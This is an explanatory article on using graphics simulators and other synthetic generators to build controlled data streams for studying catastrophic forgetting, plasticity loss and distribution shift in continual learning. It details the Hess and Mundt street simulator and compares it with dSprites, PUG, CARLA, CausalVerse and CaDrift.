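# Controlled synthetic data streams from graphics simulators for studying how learned systems change over time

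## What a controlled synthetic stream is and why it is used

A controlled synthetic data stream is a sequence of computer-generated data, most often images or video, in which a researcher has decided in advance what will change, by how much and when. Machine-learning researchers build such streams to study how changes in the data affect a model. Real data also change, but usually in several ways at once and rarely with a record of what changed.

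*A Procedural World Generation Framework for Systematic Evaluation of Continual Learning* (Hess, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator, built with the video game software Unreal Engine 4, in which a car with a fixed camera drives down a street. The program generates the street ahead of the car and deletes it behind, so the road never ends. One experiment lowers the light in five stages, from 76.8 lux (the unit of illumination) to 19.2, 9.6, 2.4 and 1.2. The sky stays clear and the colour of the light stays the same, while buildings, trees, street lamps, people and cars are still placed at random. A neural network learns to name these objects at one light level, then at the next, without going back to the earlier footage. If it then does badly on the bright street it began with, the researchers know what changed in between because they set the changes themselves.

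### Terms

The street footage is a data stream, meaning data that reach a learner in a fixed order over time, not as one shuffled set. The same material in another order is a different stream. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and supports it with a small experiment in which one network learned to imitate another whose behaviour drifted along a set path. Running the path backwards reversed the pattern of what the learner had lost by the end. Each of the five light levels is a task, a stretch of the stream that the researcher treats as one unit for training or scoring. The researcher decides where one task stops and the next starts, because nothing in the stream marks the boundary.

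A generative factor is one adjustable setting of the simulated world, such as light intensity, fog density, or whether trees exist.

Moving a generative factor usually produces a distribution shift, which is a change in one of three things: the probability of the inputs, p(x), the probability of the labels, p(y), or the relation between them, p(y|x). Dimming the street changes p(x) because dark pictures become common, but a tree in the dark is still a tree. Leaving an avenue for a bare road changes p(y) because trees become rarer. A change in p(y|x) is easier to illustrate with language than with streets. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) mentions the word "sick", which traditionally meant ill and can now also mean "cool". Distinguishing these changes helps explain why a model fails. A change in p(x) alone would not hurt a model that predicted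 correctly for every possible input, as *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) notes. So when dimmer light hurts a model, the model had learned something that held only for brighter pictures. A domain is a set of conditions under which data is collected, such as clear daytime, and the source domain is the one on which a model first trained.

Continual learning is training a model on data that arrive in sequence, without free access to all the earlier data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) shows why this is useful with a case from Bosch, the German engineering company. Over five years, Bosch added 25 product configurations to its data, and its maintenance models had to handle each new configuration while the older ones stayed in production. Industrial machines generate so much sensor data that storing and retraining on all of it (joint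 training) is often infeasible.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. For example, a network that could identify cars at noon gets them wrong after training on footage from midnight. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the current data, and nothing in the ordinary procedure protects the values that earlier performance depended on. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the damage would be mild, since many tiny adjustments might mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 that it was drastic, and called it "catastrophic" because people forget far less in comparable conditions. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them when their data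 are mixed together.

Loss of plasticity means that a network gets worse at learning anything new after long training on changing data. It is separate from forgetting, since a network can forget old skills and still learn quickly, or keep them and be unable to add new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two classes of photographs apart, such as cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Early on, the networks reached up to 88% correct. By the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, although the later pairs were no harder. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, also found the problem in language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters,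 with a later onset in the larger ones.

### The usual test and what is wrong with it

Most continual learning research uses a fixed image set split by class rather than a simulator. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, becomes five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) still treats this sequence as a standard benchmark. CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, is split the same way, with 2 to 50 classes per task. A variant keeps all the classes in every task but changes the images, either by rotating them or by scrambling their pixels in a new fixed pattern for each task.

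These tests take few resources to run, are repeatable, and are easy to compare across papers. Korte and colleagues criticise them at length but also credit them with much of what is reliably known about forgetting.

One of the two complaints Hess and colleagues made is that splitting data by class ignores changing environments. A car drives into nightfall or snow while the kinds of object around it stay the same, whereas a class split would show it only trees and then only pedestrians. In the vocabulary of van de Ven and colleagues, the split tests are mostly class-incremental, meaning that new categories keep arriving, while the driving problem is domain-incremental, meaning that the categories stay the same and the conditions change. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. In the simulated street, several methods that helped with new classes did worse than no protection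 against forgetting when the weather changed.

The other complaint is that results on a standard set of photographs are hard to explain. Nobody controlled how the photographs were produced or chosen, so two classes may differ in background, colour, framing and lighting all at once. A good score then shows that a method works on this set, but hardly anything about why it works or where else it would.

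Of the two complaints, the one about explanation has held up better. Later benchmarks built from real images do include gradual drift in conditions. But when Korte and colleagues reviewed representative benchmarks in 2026, they found none that varied how gradually the data change separately from how the learner meets them (in one block, say, or in a passing stream). Even the standard random split of CIFAR-100 does not specify how similar the classes within a task are, and two papers that use it may have trained on different sequences of tasks. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) adds that the dominance of this one set-up encourages methods that suit little else. This view is not quite independent, since Mundt is an author of both papers. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) starts from a different point but reaches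 a similar conclusion, objecting that the usual method adds artificial, abrupt changes to a dataset collected for another purpose.

Does the abruptness matter? Liu and Mou checked. They kept the standard plasticity benchmarks as they were and varied only the transitions, for example by blending each image under the old pixel scrambling with the same image under the new one, (1 − α) parts old to α parts new, and raising α in small steps from 0 to 1. Across four benchmarks the networks kept their plasticity far longer when the change was gradual. So a feature of the tests that experimenters had mostly taken for granted was producing a good part of the effect they were measuring. It does not produce all of it, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw some loss of plasticity even when their training mixture of languages never changed. Still, this is the sort of finding that a split dataset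 cannot deliver and a stream with an adjustable rate of change can. (Liu and Mou needed no 3D graphics for it, which is worth remembering when choosing tools.)

### What a simulator adds

A simulator can label its data exactly and automatically, because the program placed every object in the scene. The simulator of Hess and colleagues records colour video together with the object class and depth of each pixel and the orientation of each surface. A simulator also provides labels for the change itself. Some researchers build detectors that raise an alarm when the data shift, and they need to know when the shift happened to score an alarm. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), they therefore work almost entirely with synthetic streams, while conceding that such streams may represent real data poorly.

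A researcher can also change one factor while holding the rest fixed, which is close to impossible in filmed video. *CRONOS* (2026) tests video models on scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, on the grounds that nobody can independently vary the viewpoint, the look of the objects, the setting and the motion in real footage while keeping the physical event the same. Synthetic runs are also repeatable. The same settings and random seed should give the same stream, and a new seed gives a fresh sample of the same experiment. Live data allow neither, so *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that watch websites for events, uses invented sites instead of live ones such as YouTube, which an experimenter cannot pause or replay.

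Synthetic streams can also be made as long as a study needs. Forgetting can appear after two tasks, but plasticity loss may take hundreds or thousands, far more than an ordinary benchmark contains. *Infinite dSprites for Disentangled Continual Learning* (Dziadzio, Yıldız and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that draws an unlimited supply of new two-dimensional shapes, each in every combination of position, size and orientation, and reported that all the major types of continual learning method eventually broke down on it. Long streams can be built from photographs too, as when Dohare and colleagues made half a million tasks by pairing up 1,000 photographic classes, but a generator provides new material for each task and records the value of every factor.

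The remaining advantage, and perhaps the most practical one for driving, is that simulators can produce rare conditions. A researcher who wants an hour of heavy snow at dusk can generate it. *PUG* (2023), a family of datasets rendered in Unreal Engine, gives autonomous driving as an example of a field where real data on rare events can be very difficult to get.

### Training, testing and studying

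People use synthetic data for three quite different purposes, and the standard of success differs for each.

Some researchers train models on synthetic images to improve performance on real ones. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), adding a modest number of Unreal Engine images, made from fairly crude 3D models, to real training images could raise the best test accuracy above what either source gave alone.

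Others test models that have finished training and learn nothing during the test. In *PUG* and *CRONOS*, the experimenter changes the lighting or the camera position and checks whether the model's answers change too. *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (2024), which generates indoor scenes, is used for both training and testing.

Hess and colleagues use the dimming street to study when a network forgets and which remedies work, rather than to improve a car's driving. Infinite dSprites and *CaDrift* (2026) also serve to study learning itself. *CaDrift* generates endless tables of numbers, not images, and the experimenter can change their causal structure on command. A stream of this kind has to provoke the failure being studied in conditions where the experimenter can trace the cause, even if it doesn't prepare a model for real roads. It is still fair to ask how far its lessons carry over to real data.

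Hess and colleagues argue that forgetting also occurs with rendered data, because the optimisation procedure overwrites densely shared weights whatever the source of the images. They conjecture that if forgetting proves unavoidable even when every factor in the data is known, there is little hope of understanding it in real-world data. Failure on a clean simulated street counts against a method more than success counts in its favour, since simulation is presumably the easier test. However, a method may also fail there because it depends on regularities of photographs that rendered scenes lack.

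### Methods that such streams put to the test

van de Ven and colleagues sort the remedies for forgetting into six groups, of which regularisation and replay are the most familiar. Test-time adaptation answers a different need, that of a model already in use.

A regularisation method penalises changes to the weights or outputs that mattered for earlier data. In the common weight-based form the network minimises

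loss on current data + ½ (θ − θ\*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ\*),

where θ stands for the weights, θ\* for their values at the end of the previous task, and Σ for an estimate of how much each weight mattered. Elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence both work this way and differ in how they arrive at Σ, which is the hard part. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's outputs instead.

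Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into later training, so the network keeps training on something like the old and new data together. This requires storage and repeated computation. Generative replay avoids storing old data by training a second model to generate imitations of it, but *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) reports that even the best such systems degrade as generated data feed back into training over time.

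Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled data while it is in use, usually without access to its original training data. *Tent* (2020) set the pattern by adjusting a small part of the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes, which makes the model more confident. Entropy is lowest when all the probability is on a single class, even if that class is wrong, so the objective does not directly prevent confident mistakes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes later methods that adjust other parts of the system, including its inputs, its prompts or all of its weights. In continual test-time adaptation, conditions keep changing while the model adapts, as they would for a car driving from noon into the dark.

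## Describing a simulated world by adjustable factors

To change one thing in a simulated world and hold the rest steady, a researcher needs a list of the things that can change and a rule for filling in everything else. The street simulator of Hess and colleagues provides both through a probabilistic generative model, which treats every feature of the scene as a random variable with a distribution that the researcher can adjust. The simulator is a good example because its makers published the model, the code and a fairly frank account of its limits.

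### The generative model

The model describes whole sub-sequences, which are stretches of video over which the settings stay constant. In the experiments a sub-sequence covered 150 street segments and lasted about 15 minutes, so the car spent some six seconds on each segment. Write Xₜ for everything in the t-th sub-sequence and Θₜ for the settings that the researcher has chosen for it. In slightly simplified form, the model is

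P(Xₜ | Θₜ) = P(Sₜ) · P(Eₜ) · P(Rₜ) · P(Wₜ) · P(Lₜ) · P(Bₜ, Trₜ, Lpₜ, Hₜ | Sₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ) · P(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Sₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ) · P(Cₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Sₜ, Rₜ).

Each term on the right is a draw or a group of draws, and the bar means "given". The letters stand for the following.

| Variable | What it covers | How the simulator draws it |
|---|---|---|
| S | street layout | a choice from a list |
| B, Tr, Lp | buildings, trees, street lamps | a choice of model, a number per segment, a random position |
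| H | pedestrians | the same, plus a walking animation and a destination |
| V | other cars | a choice of model, a random position and speed |
| C | the car that carries the camera | a choice of model, with camera settings that the researcher fixes |
| W | weather | one of five conditions, then the strength of its effects |
| L | light | an intensity and a time of day |
| E | whether each category of object exists | one yes-or-no draw per category |
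| R | how surfaces reflect light | four yes-or-no switches |

The product form lets a researcher change one factor at a time. Each term has its own share of the settings Θₜ, so raising the probability of fog changes P(Wₜ) and leaves the other terms as they were. Streets, houses and crowds follow the same distributions in fog as in sunshine. This is unrealistic, since fewer people walk in the rain and drivers slow down. Hess and colleagues chose simple independent draws as a starting point and note that the model could include dependencies, for instance to imitate a particular city. For studying forgetting, the independence is mostly convenient, because if accuracy falls when the rain starts, thinner crowds cannot be the reason.

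The symbols to the right of each bar show what each term depends on. S appears in the terms for objects because the shape of a street segment determines where trees and people can stand, and E appears because objects are placed only if their category is present.

Most of the variables are categorical, meaning that each takes one value from a finite list and each value has a probability. By default all values are equally likely, so each of the simulator's ten buildings appears about one time in ten. A researcher can fix any random factor, without changing the model, by putting all the probability on one value. For example, weather can be clear, rain, snow, fog or overcast, and the probabilities (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) guarantee rain.

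Street layout bends this pattern a little. The program draws the number of straight segments in a row from a normal distribution centred on four, and then places either a curve or a crossing, with equal chance. There are two curves and three crossings, so each curve has a probability of 1/4 at that point and each crossing 1/6. (The road thus has a short memory of its own, which the compact formula leaves out.)

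A Bernoulli variable is a yes-or-no draw with an adjustable probability. Five of them control whether buildings, trees, street lamps, people and other cars exist, so the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) produces a street with only buildings and trees. Setting the number of lamps, people and cars to zero would have the same effect, but the existence switches make it easier for researchers to introduce object categories one after another. Other Bernoulli variables add fog or cloud to rain and snow.

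The third kind is the bounded uniform variable, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits. For example, each type of street segment has a marked area for trees, and the program places each tree at a random point inside it, which keeps trees out of the road. Every category of object has its own area, and the areas do not overlap, so the program doesn't need to check whether a tree stands inside a house. Car speeds fall between limits that the designers judged realistic for a city, and weather effects range in strength from 0 to 1. The number of objects is chosen the same way but in whole numbers, up to a maximum per segment of four buildings, eight people, two other cars, four lamps and six trees.

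### One step of the loop

Unreal Engine updates the scene many times a second. At each update the program moves the people and cars, extends the street if the camera car has driven far enough, and saves a frame if one is due. In the documentation published with the source code, Hess, Mundt and colleagues explain how the program extends the street.

The building block is a tile, which consists of a street segment, its two sidewalks and the land beside them. Seven tiles exist at a time, enough to reach past the distance that the camera can see. Near the end of each street segment sits an invisible trigger, and when the camera car touches it the program runs through these steps:

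1. It adds one to its count of tiles passed, and stops if the video has reached its planned length.
2. It checks whether the current sub-sequence has had all its tiles and, if so, loads the next group of settings.
3. It deletes the oldest tile and everything on it.
4. It draws a new street layout and attaches the segment to a marker at the far end of the last one. Chance decides the layout but not the location.
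5. It fills the new tile from the middle outwards. The street segment gets its cars, the sidewalks get people, trees and lamps, and the land beyond them gets buildings.

People walk to random points on their own sidewalk and then pick new ones. Cars follow their lanes, turn at random at crossings and brake for obstacles.

The program renders each frame up to four times from the same view, to record colour, depth, surface orientation (the surface normals) and object class. Each render uses its own virtual camera with the same settings as the main one. To record object class, the program assigns each object a number between 0 and 255 when placing it, then renders that number in place of the object's colour.

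When the program deletes a tile, it also deletes the objects that belong to it, except for cars. Cars can drive from one tile to the next, so the program removes a car only when there is no street left beneath it. The other cars and the camera car carry their state over from the previous sub-sequence, while the program generates trees, weather and everything else anew. The formula therefore contains Vₜ₋₁ and Cₜ₋₁ but no other variable from an earlier sub-sequence.

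With this arrangement, some changes made mid-stream appear later than others. Object settings apply only to new tiles, whereas weather and light settings apply to the whole scene. If the settings switch from a bare street in sunshine to a tree-lined street in rain, the rain should start everywhere at once, but the first tree appears at the far end of the street and the car reaches it later. At the switch, up to six tiles still follow the old settings, which is a little over half a minute of driving at the pace of the experiments. That is a small part of 15 minutes, but a study of how a learner reacts just after a change would have to allow for it. Cars from the old sub-sequence can also drive into a new one that should have none.

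### Settings, speed and repeat runs

The researcher writes the settings in advance in a JSON file, a plain-text format that pairs names with values. One part of the file sets the frame rate, resolution, kinds of output, random seed and number of tiles that exist at a time for the whole stream. The other part has a block for each sub-sequence, which sets its length in tiles, the curvature of the road, the weather, the light, surface switches, which categories appear, the number of objects and the probability of each model. The researcher assigns these probabilities to folder and file names, and so can favour one particular birch or all birches.

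To get a street without trees, the researcher has to switch off the tree category or set the number of trees to zero. If the researcher instead sets the probability of every tree to zero, the program places the first tree in the list every time.

On a GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, the simulator produces about 15 frames per second at 960 by 540 pixels with all four outputs, and 28 with colour and one other output. These speeds do not limit the smoothness of the video, because the program can slow down simulated time until the hardware keeps up. Hess and colleagues saved only five frames per second for their experiments because their network processed each image separately and did not need smooth motion.

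The camera's exposure is fixed because automatic adjustment would brighten the picture as the light fell and cancel part of the change under study. With a fixed exposure, the light levels make sense only relative to this camera. Real daylight runs to thousands of lux, while the brightest stage of the dimming experiment was 76.8 lux.

All random draws come from a single random number generator with a single seed, so reusing the seed repeats a run exactly. But removing the trees from a street should also change its buildings and pedestrians, because a run with trees uses some of the random numbers to choose and place them, which shifts every later draw. The probabilities for buildings and pedestrians stay the same, so this hardly matters for average results over a long stream. A researcher who wants pairs of images that are identical except for the trees would need a separate sequence of random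 numbers for each category. Changing only the light intensity need not cause the problem, because it adds no objects.

### Factors that do not come apart

The formula gives weather a single symbol, but rain changes a picture in several ways. It adds falling streaks, splashes on the ground, puddles on the road and drops on the camera lens, and the program may add cloud or fog as well. Hess and colleagues gave the precipitation, the ground cover and the lens effects separate strength settings, so a researcher can keep the rain and remove the puddles. Simply comparing clear weather with rain does not separate these effects. One of the methods they tested handled the weather poorly, and they suspected that it had trouble reproducing puddles and similar traces, but they could not confirm this because all the effects appeared together in the stream.

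The time of day sets both the angle and the colour of the sunlight, because the engine calculates the sun's position and then looks up the matching tint. To study low sun without reddish light, a researcher would have to alter the program. Intensity is a separate setting, so the dimming experiment could leave the colour unchanged. The simulator does not support night scenes, so the darkest stage of that experiment shows a daytime street under very weak sunlight. Changing the intensity can also affect how much detail is visible. At the brightest level the picture begins to over-expose and loses detail in its lightest areas, so the first step down in light restores some detail.

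Clouds have the opposite fault, because the simulator leaves out a connection found in nature. They neither cast shadows nor block the sun, although they do affect the diffuse light from the sky. Hess and colleagues advise also lowering the sun's intensity to make an overcast day look right. Changing only the cloud setting would put a grey sky above a street with sharp shadows, and a network might learn a link between the two that doesn't hold on real streets.

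Adding traffic also changes how long the camera spends on each stretch of road and how many nearly identical frames it records, because the camera car brakes behind slower cars. When Hess and colleagues turned their video into a set of images for classification, they skipped frames that were exact repeats. This removes the duplicates recorded while the car waits at a crossing, but not the nearly identical frames recorded while it drives slowly.

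Some mixing of effects would happen in any simulator, because factors that the researcher controls independently still affect the same image. Trees hide the buildings behind them and cast shadows on the road, no matter how carefully the program separates the random draws for trees and buildings.

### A short list of parts

The "endless" street is built from a small stock of assets, the ready-made 3D objects, textures and animations that a simulator places in a scene. There are 6 street layouts, 10 buildings, 7 trees, 1 street lamp, 2 car models and 19 people. At perhaps three trees per segment, a sub-sequence of 150 segments contains about 450 trees, so each of the seven models appears more than sixty times on average. Hess and colleagues accept that patterns must recur once the stock runs out, but they correctly note that random positions, weather and light still allow a very large number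 of combinations. These combinations do not add new objects, so the simulator suits studies of a changing environment far better than studies of plasticity that need hundreds of new classes.

The assets also come with fixed combinations of attributes. One car model has three colours and the other has four, and each coloured car is a single item in the list. Because colour is not a separate variable, a researcher who wants the cars to turn gradually from blue to red has to change the probabilities of whole cars, which may also change the mix of body shapes. Each human figure likewise has a fixed body type, skin colour, age and gender. Hess and colleagues say that shape and colour could become separate variables and leave this to future work. The only general control over colour is one of the four surface switches, which turns every object in the world grey.

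Why does bundling matter for a study of learning? Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, work through a version of the problem in logic. Let g be the true rule for a label, and let c be some other feature that is present in every positive training example and absent from every negative one. A learned rule r then classifies the training data perfectly whenever

(g and c) implies r, and r implies (g or c).

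So r must be true when both g and c hold and false when neither does, but it can take any value when only one of them holds. A learner with perfect training accuracy may have found the true rule, the accidental feature or some mixture of the two. Such an accidental feature is called a confounder. The clearest case in the street simulator is the lamp, because every lamp has the same shape. "Is a street lamp" and "has exactly this outline" coincide in the training video, and also in the test video, because the test street uses the same assets. A high score shows that the network can find this lamp in new places and under new conditions, which is enough for a study of forgetting but is little evidence that it can recognize lamps in general.

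For their own experiments, Busch and colleagues rendered simple scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program, building on the CLEVR framework for such scenes. Each image contains four objects, each with one of 2 sizes, 2 materials, 3 shapes and 8 colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The true rule for a positive image is that it contains a sphere and a small cube. Each of three tasks adds its own confounder to the positive images: a blue object in the first, a metal one in the second and a large one in the third. Because the attributes vary separately, the researchers could also render a test set in which only the true rule determined the label, and so check which rule a network had learned. Such a test is much harder to build with cars whose colour and shape can't be varied separately.

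A researcher could add more assets to the street simulator with some effort. Hess and colleagues were not licensed to pass on all the 3D models in editable form, so they released the simulator in two versions. The ready-to-run program contains every asset in encrypted form, and users can change its settings but cannot add objects. Adding objects requires the source code, which lacks many of the original assets and needs Windows 10, Unreal Engine 4.26 and some experience with the engine. The surface materials of new objects must include the switches for colour and reflection before the simulation starts, and puddles and snow form only on materials that include a function from a commercial weather add-on.

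### Upkeep and reuse since 2021

Hess and colleagues do not appear to have developed the simulator further. The ready-to-run program, *Endless Continual Learning Simulator Standalone Application* (Hess, Mundt and colleagues, 2021), is version 1.0 and dates from 4 June 2021. The accompanying videos and image sets, *Endless Continual Learning Simulator* (Hess, Mundt and colleagues, 2021), appeared on the same day and were still at version 1.0 in May 2026. The paper came out in 2021 in the datasets track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

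There is little sign of reuse either. *Where is the Truth?*, which Mundt co-wrote, cites the simulator only as an example of controlled distribution change and uses new scenes for its own data. One study is weak evidence, and this one needed attributes that the simulated street lacked. Still, the simulator has probably not become a common tool if one of its makers did not use it for a study three years later.

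The videos and image crops, about 18.6 gigabytes in total, remain the easiest part to use because anyone can download them and they don't require Windows or Unreal Engine. They cover the three streams of the original experiments: one introduces new classes, one dims the light and one changes the weather. The factors are fixed in these files, so a researcher who wants a different rate of dimming, or snow before rain, has to run the 2021 program or choose another generator.

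## Choosing a generator

The street simulator of Hess and colleagues works well for studying weather and light, but it has few objects and no night. Researchers have built many other generators, from a script that draws flat shapes to a full driving simulator. More realistic generators usually need more computation per image and are harder to control completely, because their scenes contain more details that nobody set. A researcher must also decide whether to run the generator or download existing data from it, and whether the generative factors should vary independently or affect one another.

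### Drawn shapes or realistic scenes

Infinite dSprites, the program by Dziadzio and colleagues, is about as simple as an image generator can be. It makes each shape as follows:

1. It picks a number of vertices at random between two limits.
2. It spaces that many points evenly around a circle, which gives a regular polygon.
3. It moves each point by a random amount, in both its distance from the centre and its angle.
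4. It joins the points with a closed spline, a curve pieced together from short polynomials. The spline has order 1, which gives straight edges, or order 3, which gives smooth curves, and the program picks between them at random.
5. It scales and centres the shape to match the others, then paints one half black so that its orientation is always visible.

The program then renders the shape at every combination of scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. With ten values for each factor, one shape yields 10,000 images. Colour is a fifth factor, which Dziadzio and colleagues kept constant in their experiments to save computation. Each image comes with the shape's identity and the exact value of every factor. The researcher sets the number of tasks, the number of shapes per task, the limits on the vertices, the amount of random movement and the range of each factor. The program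 installs as a Python package and uses no 3D models.

The images have no background, shadows or camera angle, so these factors cannot explain a change in accuracy, but the program also cannot be used to study how they affect a learner.

A team at Meta, Mila and the University of Montreal built *PUG* to combine realism and control. They import ready-made 3D objects and backgrounds into Unreal Engine and package the result as a program that runs on Linux servers. A researcher lists the settings for an image in a short file, and a Python library called TorchMultiverse sends them to the running program, which returns the image.

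One of the resulting datasets, PUG: Animals, contains 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. If a network recognises the elephant on a road but not in a museum, the background must be responsible, because the elephant is the same 3D model. The team contrasts this with NICO++, a collection of photographs in which every image has its own background.

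Rendering one 512 by 512 pixel PUG image takes about a second on a V100, a graphics card for data centres. The team used 64 cards and finished PUG: Animals in about an hour. At this speed, a single card would take 75 minutes to render the 4,500 frames that Hess and colleagues saved from each 15-minute stretch of street, while their own simulator takes about five. The comparison is rough, since the cards and image sizes differ. The team released only still images and left video and rendering during training to future work. A stream made with PUG is therefore a series of separate pictures, which is enough for an image classifier but not for a learner that uses motion.

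### Running a simulator or downloading its output

CARLA is an open-source simulator for research on self-driving cars. According to CARLA's documentation, it renders cities, highways and rural roads with vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather, and a Python or C++ script controls all of them. The script can mount cameras, radars and lidars (laser distance sensors) on a car and save their readings with the correct labels.

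CARLA's code reference lists 14 numerical settings for the weather, the air and the sun, including cloud cover, rain, puddles, surface wetness, wind, fog density, and the sun's height and compass direction. In *WeatherParameters.h*, the source file that defines these settings, cloud cover can take any value from 0 to 100. A script can change the settings while the car is driving, so it can lower the sun a fraction of a degree at a time instead of jumping between a few light levels.

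These controls depend on the version of CARLA. In December 2024 the project moved to a newer Unreal Engine for better graphics. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) lists the features that were lost. Users could no longer change the clouds, rain, fog or position of the sun, so this version was unsuitable for studying changing weather. Only one of the old towns remained. The program ran at 24 to 25 frames per second at best, and the project recommended a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory. The older line continued alongside it, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes additions such as left-hand traffic and pedestrians in wheelchairs. Version 1.0 runs on Unreal Engine 5.8 and lets scripts control the weather again. TIER IV (2026), a Japanese company that develops driving software, announced in November 2026 that it had contributed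 to that version. If researchers report using CARLA without naming the version, readers cannot tell which factors they could have changed.

The same script can also produce different images in different versions of the engine. A recorded dataset avoids this problem because everyone trains on identical files, and nobody needs the engine or an expensive graphics card. SHIFT and CarlaTTA are datasets of this kind, both recorded in CARLA. But a recorded dataset may lack a condition that a study later needs.

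In *CausalVerse*, a collection of simulated scenes, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for recovering the hidden causes behind an image. One method requires at least 2n + 1 distinct views of a scene, where n is the number of hidden variables that differ between views. It did poorly on their recorded images, which had only four views. When they rendered one of the scenes again, as 40,040 images with enough views, its score clearly improved. The simulator let them check whether the poor result came from the method or from the missing views.

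A recording that contains every combination of its factors is a useful compromise. A researcher can build many different streams from PUG: Animals by sorting its images, such as one in which the share of museum images rises from 0 to 100 per cent as they replace road images. But the recording has no setting halfway between a road and a museum, and it has only three animal sizes, so it cannot show an animal growing smoothly.

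### Independent or linked factors

Most factors in the street simulator vary independently, but CausalVerse makes some factors depend on others. Its 24 scenes cover people in rooms, physical processes, robots and city traffic. For each scene, Chen and colleagues specified a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. The program draws the causes at random and computes the effects from them.

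In one scene, a cylinder of height h and radius r rests on a spring of stiffness k. The cylinder's mass is proportional to hr², and the spring's compression is proportional to the mass divided by k, so doubling the radius quadruples the compression. To double the radius at the same height and compression, a researcher must also make the spring four times as stiff, so changing one visible feature alone requires changing two parameters.

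With a physics simulator, the researcher can change the law that connects cause and effect. Chen and colleagues suggest rendering falling objects under gravity of 4.9, 9.8 and 14.7 metres per second squared. An object dropped from two metres would land after about 0.90, 0.64 or 0.52 seconds, but the first frame would look the same each time. A network that learned to predict the landing time from that frame would face a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stayed the same.

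The causal links in the physical scenes follow standard mechanics, and those in traffic follow conventions such as stopping at red lights. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the links in the pictures of people, such as gender influencing clothing, are arbitrary, and that the images lack natural sensor noise. Readers may want to check the size of the videos before downloading them, because the paper gives 3 million frames in its abstract and 300 million in its main text. With about 140,000 videos, that is either 21 frames per video or more than 2,000.

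*CaDrift* also uses a causal graph but generates tables instead of images. Each column is a variable in the graph. Columns without causes take random values, and every other column is a function of its causes, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. One column serves as the label. To change p(x) alone, a researcher shifts the distribution of a column that has no causes. To change p(y|x), the researcher replaces the function that produces the label or swaps two classes. The researcher can also set how many rows the change takes.

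Neighbouring rows in a real stream tend to resemble each other, whereas many older synthetic generators draw each row afresh. *CaDrift* computes a column without causes as

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + αθ + Nₜ, with Nₜ = ρNₜ₋₁ + ε,

where θ is a new random draw, ε is random noise, and α and ρ control how much of the past carries over. In the main experiments α was 0.05, so each value kept 95 per cent of the one before it. A standard statistical test then found correlation over time in every column, as it did in two real datasets, on electricity and weather. It found none in two of the older generators.

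These tables need no rendering, but researchers can still use them to explain results in fairly fine detail. In two of the researchers' streams, accuracy did not visibly drop when p(x) changed at row 500, but it did when the rule for the label changed later. When the learners predicted a number instead of a class, changes in p(x) also affected the error. On one stream, TabPFN, a pretrained network that uses recent rows as its examples, averaged 69 per cent correct, against 88 per cent for the best method. The researchers could explain why it declined after the rule changed. TabPFN looked back over 1,000 rows, but each rule lasted only 500, so its examples came from two different rules.

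Researchers with exact control over their data do not always use it. At one point in that stream, the researchers moved the class centres and replaced the function behind one of the columns in the same step, so it is impossible to tell from a drop in accuracy there which change mattered.

### Comparison

Asset licences also affect the choice, because other researchers may need to extend or regenerate a stream. *PUG* uses some objects bought from Epic, the maker of Unreal Engine, and others from the Sketchfab website, so anyone reusing them must follow the suppliers' terms. CARLA's developers made its buildings and vehicles for the simulator and let others use them freely.

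| | Infinite dSprites | *PUG* | CARLA | CausalVerse | *CaDrift* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors exposed | shape, colour, scale, orientation, position | object, background, size, texture, camera, lighting | weather, sun, traffic, sensors | 3 to about 100 linked variables per scene | causal graph, column distributions, functions |
| Change during a sequence | between images; no video | between images; no video released | at any moment, but no weather control in version 0.10.0 | objects move within a video; gravity changes between videos | at any row |
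| Labels | shape and all factor values | all factor values | sensor ground truth | causal variables and graph | class or number, and the time and type of each shift |
| Realism | very low | high, for still images | high, for driving | high, but no sensor noise | no images; rows correlated over time |
| Rendering cost | very low | about 1 second per image on a V100 | at most 24 to 25 frames per second in version 0.10.0 | depends on the scene, which may need Blender, Unreal Engine or a robot simulator | none |
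| Licence limits on assets | no outside assets | Epic and Sketchfab terms | free to use with credit; the engine has its own terms | assets from several projects, each with its own terms | no assets |

### Matching the generator to the question

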